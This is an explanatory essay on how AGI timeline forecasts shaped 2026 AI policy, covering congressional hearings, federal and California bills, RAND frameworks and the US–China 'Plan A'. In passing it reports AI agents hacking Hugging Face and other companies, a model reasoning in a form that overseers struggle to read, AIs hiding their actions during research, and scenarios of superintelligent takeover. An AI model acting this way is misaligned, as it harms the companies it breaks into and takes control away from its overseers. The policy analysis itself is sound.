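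Kokotajlo said AI companies could automate the whole research process "any year now" and gave it about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. A company that did this would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and its human staff would be more like a board of directors than managers. He feared that if far more capable agents behaved the same way in a year or two, people might not notice until it was too late.

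He recommended much more transparency. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. He wanted the government to intervene rather than wait for the companies to slow down on their own.

A cut from 50% to 10% would leave the companies with a fifth of their research computing. If their total computing power grows 3.3x a year, in line with the supply of AI chips, they would be back to the original amount after

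log 5 ÷ log 3.3 ≈ 1.35 years,

or about 16 months. The cap would therefore put research computing about 16 months behind where it would otherwise be, without stopping its growth. That is a substantial delay for someone who expects automated research in 2028, and a small one for someone who expects it in 2045.

The other witnesses covered more immediate problems:

- **Marius Hobbhahn**, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He asked for independent evaluations throughout development and for companies to keep models' reasoning readable.
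- **Paul Ohm**, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Many criminal laws require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI.
- **Kurt Gaudette** of the industrial security firm Dragos said AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and easier. An AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, had failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

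Hobbhahn also gave the shortest timeline of the day. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen one of OpenAI's models reason partly in something other than English.

Senators argued about liability and China more than about dates. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most of his Republican colleagues stayed closer to President Trump's position. Rick Scott warned repeatedly about the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst wanted to keep innovating to avoid falling behind China. Ashley Moody asked about fraud, transparency and incident reporting. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, doubted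 that voluntary commitments would be enough. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, promoted a Hawley bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed soon after his testimony, so senators who rely on the hearing record will be using an outdated one. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early December his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was May 2027. That is more than a year and a half earlier than the date he gave the Senate for much the same milestone.

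### New York City

Five days after the Senate hearing, the New York City Council called all 51 of its members to hear from former AI company staff. Gioino reports that it was the first such hearing since 2022. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses. The council was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin.

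Coxon told the council that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He gave no date, which makes the forecast difficult to turn into policy. A council that thinks it has two years should act differently from one that thinks it has thirty, even if both accept the same overall risk. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how large the risk was. In any case, a city has little power over how companies in California train their models.

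### Short timelines, opposed policies

The people who brought short timelines or warnings of a race to Congress wanted quite different things:

| Speaker | View of when | Policy attached |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Export controls, federal testing, more power, faster government adoption |
| Beall, June 2025 | Possibly before anyone is ready | Export controls, classified tests, narrow talks with China |
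| Representative Ritchie Torres, June 2025 | No date, but whoever gets superintelligence first will probably dominate the century | Race China with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and keep tax credits for clean energy |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Automated AI researchers possible within two years | Independent evaluation throughout development |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Transparency, and less computing power for AI research |

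People who agree on when transformative AI will arrive can still disagree about whether to race or slow down, because that choice also depends on what China would do and whether anyone could control the AI that wins the race. Ernst and Gallego, for example, could both accept Kokotajlo's date without changing their minds about China. At the September hearing, Ernst said that if the United States paused, China would not. Gallego replied that a government that restricts the internet so severely was unlikely to let rogue agents run wild in its economy.

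The forecasters think an American slowdown would slow China too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and a slowdown delays them by six. If China's pace doesn't change, the lead shrinks to six months. If the slowdown also delays China by three months, the lead is still nine. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer matters more to the argument than whether automated research arrives in 2027 or 2028.

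Clark rejected the idea that safety and speed conflict. He compared AI with cars, which people buy partly because of their seat belts and airbags. The comparison works for defects customers notice, but it's less convincing for a danger that appears only inside the company, such as an AI that hides what it is doing during research, because no customer would see the difference.

### Who rejects the alarm, and whose dates do officials use?

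Several senior officials have dismissed warnings about fast progress. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because no leading company's models were pulling far ahead of the others.

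Sacks had a point about the companies, which have stayed closer together than *AI 2027* predicted. But AI progress could still accelerate while the companies remain close, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since made rapid acceleration look more likely than it did that summer.

The administration has nevertheless become more involved. Just before the September hearing, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House group called the SI Force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the administration as now, in effect, approving models before release. Officials may want to inspect a model because it might hack a bank, even if they don't believe that AGI is near.

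A different complaint is that officials who do believe in early dates got them from the companies. The clearest case is from May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. She said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected this "already next year". When asked for evidence, the Commission cited statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Dozens of academics then signed an open letter asking her to retract the claim, which they regarded as marketing.

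They were right about the process, because the Commission could have shown how uncertain the date was by reporting the whole range of forecasts. Available surveys of researchers and expert panels gave median dates for human-level AI that were decades later. But the wider field isn't necessarily the better guide, since its forecast for mathematics was badly wrong. "Approach human reasoning" is also so vague that von der Leyen could now claim to have been right.

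At the June 2025 hearing, too, the only witness to name a year worked for an AI company. Congress could easily correct for this by inviting both a witness who expects transformative AI soon and one who expects it later.

### What do the bills say about time?

The three main federal bills of 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The timing of their provisions matters because a rule can arrive after the thing it is supposed to control:

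| Bill | What it would do | How it depends on timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Outside checks have to keep up with new models |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Applies whenever a model is ready for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

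None of these rules depends on a forecast being correct. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, its approval requirement would apply even if the next dangerous model took twenty years to appear. However, a rule about release could miss the stage that most worries people like Kokotajlo, because a company could use a model in-house to automate research before asking to release it. The SAFE AI Act covers this stage by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

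The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could make companies set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", and could require "meaningful human oversight". They think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The 18-month wait is the draft's biggest weakness. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in 18 months, from one working week to more than seven months of work. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo had told the Senate there was an even chance of automated research. But 18 months is not long for a regulator that has to hire staff and write tests.

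Timelines can change how people read an ordinary-looking provision, as an earlier proposal shows. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may see that as a brief pause while Congress works out national rules, but for someone who expects it in 2028, the three years cover the whole period that matters. The three bills now under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place.

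That decision matters because California has moved faster. In early December a state senator introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies spend on advanced AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to speed up their own research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues support the bill, but worry that even that date could be too late. They think the bill might gain "a year or so", an estimate they call quite optimistic.

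The draft of SB 27 leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. It also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, an exemption that will cover more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years a company could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with a twenty-seventh of the computation. Independent checks on how companies report their computing power wouldn't begin until October 2028.

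A company that expects powerful AI soon won't necessarily support the strictest bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive set out his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company that really expects powerful AI by mid-2028 has a strong reason to want rules quickly, but it could also lose a lot of money from them.

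### How do Europe, Britain and the UN handle dates?

Von der Leyen's speech was unusual, because European law mostly avoids dates for AGI. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of when it appears. But the EU's voluntary code of practice gives forecasts a formal role by asking companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached by their existing models. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The US government could learn a lot from answers like these, since they concern specific dangers that each company is well placed to foresee.

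The British government has preferred scenarios to a single forecast. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios*, the Government Office for Science described five possible futures, including one called "AI Disappoints", and did not choose between them. Britain also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts nominated by about 30 countries agreed in January 2025 that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. This fairly summarizes the disagreement, but ministers must still decide which possibility to prepare for first.

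A panel set up by former presidents of the UN General Assembly warned in 2025 that AGI could arrive within the decade. It recommended a special session of the assembly, a treaty on AGI and a study of a possible UN agency. The assembly instead created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, with the first meetings planned for 2026 and 2027. That schedule suits a problem that develops over decades, but if AI research became fully automated soon after one meeting, the world could change greatly before the next.

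### Did the forecasts change policy?

The best evidence of influence is a record of forecasters helping to write or shape a measure. SB 27, a bill that California has not passed, comes closest. Lifland and colleagues say they advised the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors the bill, and the bill's two main limits are ideas they had published in August. Kokotajlo had recommended a similar cap to the Senate in September. This shows that forecasters influenced the bill's design, but not that a particular date persuaded anyone.

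Similar wording is much weaker evidence. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities also resemble proposals from the AI Futures Project. But more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The sponsors could have got the idea from that letter, from a company or from their own staff.

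The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports plans for Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster behind the biological anchors model, to brief senators on 16 September alongside Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark. Such access isn't proof of influence, since senators attend many briefings that change nothing.

The rival explanation is that lawmakers acted because AI agents broke into real companies. The timing supports it. *AI 2027* had been public for more than 15 months when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack on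 Hugging Face. A headline from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, gives the same explanation for Congress's wider interest: *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Some members of Congress had taken up advanced AI before the attack, though. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing it in September 2025, and Trahan and Obernolte published their draft in June 2026. Moran had asked Clark and Beall about automated AI research 13 months before he co-sponsored the shutdown bill. The attack may have given him a reason to act on a worry he already had.

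Lawmakers usually cite both incidents and warnings when explaining their proposals. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies' models "hack other companies' systems", and Don Beyer cites recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". None of the three sponsors mentions a date for AGI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, lists expert warnings, rogue agents and progress "far more rapidly than we originally assumed". The last of these concerns timelines, but he doesn't say whose forecast he had in mind.

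Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI about seven weeks after the first bill responding to the attack, and only two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connects the investigation both to the attack and to Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used recent warnings about human extinction to strengthen his case. The attack was the subject of the inquiry, but Coxon's warning may well have determined its timing. New details about the attack could also have prompted it, and a resignation that makes headlines is very different from a forecaster's median estimate.

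Incidents and forecasts are also hard to separate because advances in AI contribute to both. The same progress that produced agents able to break into Hugging Face led forecasters to move their dates earlier. Some of the same organizations also provide information about both. METR measures the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate, and its president described the attack to the Senate.

The content of the bills is better evidence of what prompted them than their dates. The attack alone would be good reason to propose liability, incident reporting, security tests and a way to shut systems down. It would be much less reason to limit how fast AI improves or how much computing power a company uses for research, since those limits make sense mainly to people who expect AI to start improving itself soon. So the incidents probably explain most of why Congress acted in 2026, while the forecasts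 better explain why a few proposals try to control the pace of AI research.

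## How should a decision depend on an uncertain date?

Besides the median date, a government has to consider how likely transformative AI is to arrive early, how long each measure takes to put in place, and how bad it would be to act too soon or too late. Two people with the same median can sensibly make opposite choices if they differ on these points.

### When is it worth starting now?

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, so work that begins in January 2027 finishes in January 2030. It costs 8 units and stays useful for three years, after which AI has changed too much for it to work. If transformative AI arrives within those years, the safeguard averts a loss of 100. Starting now pays off if

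chance of arrival in 2030–2032 × 100 > 8,

which means any chance above 8%. At 20%, the safeguard averts an expected loss of 20 for a cost of 8, so the government should start. At 5% it averts only 5, and the government should spend the money on something else.

Here are three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Before 2030 | 2030–2032 | 2033–2035 | Later or never | Median | Expected loss averted |
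|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 15% | 50% | End of 2035 | 20 |
| B | 2% | 5% | 43% | 50% | End of 2035 | 5 |
| C | 90% | 5% | 2% | 3% | Before 2030 | 5 |

A and B have the same median, but only A justifies the safeguard. C, the most alarming of the three, doesn't justify it either, because the safeguard would almost certainly come too late. Someone who believes C should look for something quicker, even if it works less well. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, for example, calls for an expert report within six months, partly because AGI may be near.

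The difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 determines whether something that takes three years to build will be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues call it "a distinction of limited operational consequence", but they also warn that many of their own proposals may not mature in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

The 8% threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.8% and almost everyone should start. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify nearly any precaution, because a big enough catastrophe outweighs any cost. The harms of acting early are easy to underestimate. Hasty rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, delay defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. If such side effects raised the cost from 8 to 25, even forecast A would no longer justify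 the safeguard.

### What is waiting worth?

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but a government can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that by January 2028 it will learn either that AI has an 80% chance of arriving in 2030–2032 or that AI won't arrive in those years. Forecast A's 20% chance of arrival in those years then implies a 25% chance of the first finding (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2), and forecast B implies a 6.25% chance.

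The government has three options. It can commit to the whole safeguard now. It can wait a year and start only if the news is alarming, in which case the safeguard is a year late and misses a third of the danger. Or it can spend 1 of the 8 units on the first year's work, then decide whether to finish on schedule. These are the expected gains:

| Choice | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | +12 | −3 |
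| Wait a year, then start if the news is alarming | +11.3 | +2.8 |
| Do the first year's work, then decide | +17.3 | +3.6 |

Doing the first year's work is the best choice under both forecasts. It replaces doing nothing as the best choice under forecast B, and under forecast A it is better than committing to the full project, which is slightly better than waiting. Cheap early steps, such as hiring engineers or testing equipment, can therefore make sense on a forecast that doesn't justify the full project.

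This assumes that the year brings useful evidence. If it doesn't, a government that believes forecast A and waits gains 5.3 instead of 12. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest timelines, the biggest decisions may come before anyone has settled the questions they depend on. But evidence has been arriving quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic moved the AI Futures Project's dates by more than a year in one month.

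### Sorting measures by timing

Sarma and colleagues' 2026 report for RAND offers a framework for making decisions without first agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

The report recommends treating forecasts as scenarios for planning. Defence planners would prepare for early AGI as they do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. This works well for deciding which plans to write, because writing a plan costs little. It works less well for deciding how much to spend, where the difference between a 20% and a 5% chance matters.

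The report then separates measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, for instance, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. Different kinds of policy also respond to different evidence:

| Kind of measure | Examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Government expertise, the ability to test AI, international forums | Now |
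| Security and safety | Safeguards against AI that could help design a pathogen | When an AI shows the ability, even before its release |
| Research and competitiveness | Research funding, training, computing infrastructure | Continuously |
| Help for workers | Unemployment insurance, retraining | When job losses or lower wages appear |

For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing equipment too early does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous ability. The last row also involves a long lead time, because retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years of legislation. A government can therefore respond to job losses only if it began preparing before they appeared.

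### Triggers and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose observable triggers for rethinking their assumptions. The two triggers described earlier are AI completing software projects of several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. But the researchers warn against triggers that would put a policy into effect automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

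The second trigger shows how hard it would be to apply an automatic rule. At OpenAI, AI may already have passed the halfway mark if the measure is hours of work, but it is far from it if the measure is who makes the important decisions. A government with an automatic rule would have to argue about which measure to use just when it needed to act.

A trigger with no consequences has the opposite problem, since officials can decide afterwards that the milestone wasn't so important. One compromise would be to commit in advance to a review, and name who will do the measuring and how soon ministers must meet. The reviews would have to be frequent, because at the latest reported pace the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow.

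According to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), US Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts that month to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whatever happens.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has also had people practise these decisions. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". Participants advise the US president after learning that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for the government's help.

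The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, too fast for the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety than about China were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with the Chinese government.

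Every group had the same scenario and 12-month timeline, so the date alone didn't determine the advice. Six runs of one scenario can't show how much a different date would have changed the advice. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that China expects AGI in one year and the other half that China expects it in ten.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to cope with surprises than prepare for a date, an approach they call resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene between a laboratory's breakthrough and its effects on the world. The speed of progress in the laboratory therefore matters less.

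They propose protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal groundwork for defences, and funding research that reduces uncertainty about AI's risks. They also want an early-warning system that detects when AI agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, so they too favour watching for thresholds.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* opposes nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build powerful AI. It calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Downes, a blogger, quotes three further objections from Kapoor: drastic interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal process of government.

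The chokepoint argument is a good one, because a country that relies on keeping AI out of the wrong hands has little to fall back on when that fails. But resilience takes a long time to build. It requires action from far more people than nonproliferation does, and the Knight essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If forecast C is right, much of the resilience work would come too late.

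### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants to change the date itself through a deal between the United States and China, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in *AI 2040*. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect. They would set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI is about as good as the top human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

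The plan also gives reasons not to go too slowly. Treaties can collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the forecasters estimate that a secret project using them would need a little over a decade to become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI. The countries would therefore have to finish the safety work within a decade or two. Some readers wanted a much longer halt, and one author replied that the stricter "Plan S" "might even be better than Plan A" (Kokotajlo and colleagues).

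According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo and his coauthors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

One part of Plan A, developing equipment to check what the other side's data centres are doing, resembles the first year's work on the safeguard. Development would take one to two years, and the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars. Without the equipment, a president who wanted a deal in 2028 couldn't get one quickly. Someone who thinks Plan A is unlikely, or isn't sure it's wise, could still support developing the equipment now.

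### What would each side's mistake cost?

Suppose governments choose resilience and AI then starts to improve itself rapidly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expected rapid self-improvement within two to ten years, and thought it would make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks a superintelligence could take control of a basically normal world within a year or two. Even a competent government would struggle to respond in that time, and he thinks the result would probably be oligarchy or extinction.

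Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments adopt drastic measures designed for superintelligence and AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, those measures would "make things much worse". A few approved companies could gain most of the power, while everyone else would wait longer for AI's benefits and for the defences it can provide.

Alexander's answer to this is weak. He writes that if AI produces only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Plan A would have delayed those innovations for no reason. The objection is reasonable, and Alexander himself writes in his post that holding back technology has usually led to preventable poverty and death.

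How much Plan A would delay them depends on its details, though. A ceiling on capabilities causes very little delay if AI never reaches it. Inspections, chip licences and deliberately slower research on algorithms would cause some delay whether or not it does. If progress is slow, Plan A would therefore do less damage than a flat ban on AI research.

Whether Plan A is worth adopting depends on the chance of an uncontrolled takeoff, how much of the damage Plan A would prevent, and how much damage it would do if it were unnecessary. The AI Futures Project and its critics disagree about all three, so agreeing on a date would resolve only part of the dispute. For a rough estimate, suppose an unnecessary Plan A does a tenth as much damage as an uncontrolled takeoff. If Plan A would certainly prevent the takeoff, it is worth adopting when the chance of an uncontrolled one is above 9%. If it would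 only halve the damage, the threshold is 17%. If an unnecessary Plan A would do half as much damage as the takeoff, these thresholds rise to 33% and 50%.

### Where they agree

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen. Sarma and colleagues consider many of these measures useful on any timeline.

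The essay also contained shared forecasts, which have done less well. Everyone expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year AI had made major discoveries in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project had moved its dates much earlier. None of the shared policies needs to change as a result. (Getting governments to adopt them is another matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the "relatively easy" ones to be a huge challenge.)

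RAND has published another strategy meant to work on any timeline. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Can a forecast make itself true?

Forecasts of AGI can change when it arrives. Predicting an early date may attract investment and talent or start a race, but it may also frighten governments into slowing AI down. Predicting a late date may discourage investors or make officials complacent.

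The best-documented parallel is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. By 1994 the American chip industry was using it as the baseline for a shared roadmap, which let firms, investors and governments plan around the same schedule.

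Fisher and Severini (2025) argue similarly in *Making AI Inevitable* that people convinced somebody will build AGI have a strong reason to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They support this with a history of ideas about technological progress, but don't measure how forecasts affect spending.

Believing a forecast isn't enough to make it come true. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, and it did not. Moore's law gave companies a target they could reach and profit from every couple of years, but the trend still eventually slowed.

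A one-off burst of enthusiasm wouldn't change the date much either. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, a forecast that raises it by 20% brings a given level forward by

log 1.2 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.13 years,

or about seven weeks. The effect is much larger if belief in AGI sustains the growth itself. A 64-fold increase takes three years at fourfold growth and six years at twofold growth. Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest here, because AI companies have raised enormous sums on the expectation of AGI. But their revenue has also grown very fast, and some investors would have put in money for that reason alone. Nobody has separated the two effects.

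A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects automated AI research soon and supports limits that would delay it. In the Two Moonshots exercise, some participants responded to the same news by trying to speed up American AI and others by seeking an agreement with China. The belief that AGI is unavoidable, rather than close, drives a race, since someone who thinks it is close but avoidable has good reason to try to stop it.

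Forecasters could make this distinction clearer by publishing several dates, each for a different policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because officials have often ignored forecasts that don't show what difference a decision would make. A legislator considering a cap on research computing needs to know when AGI would arrive with and without the cap.
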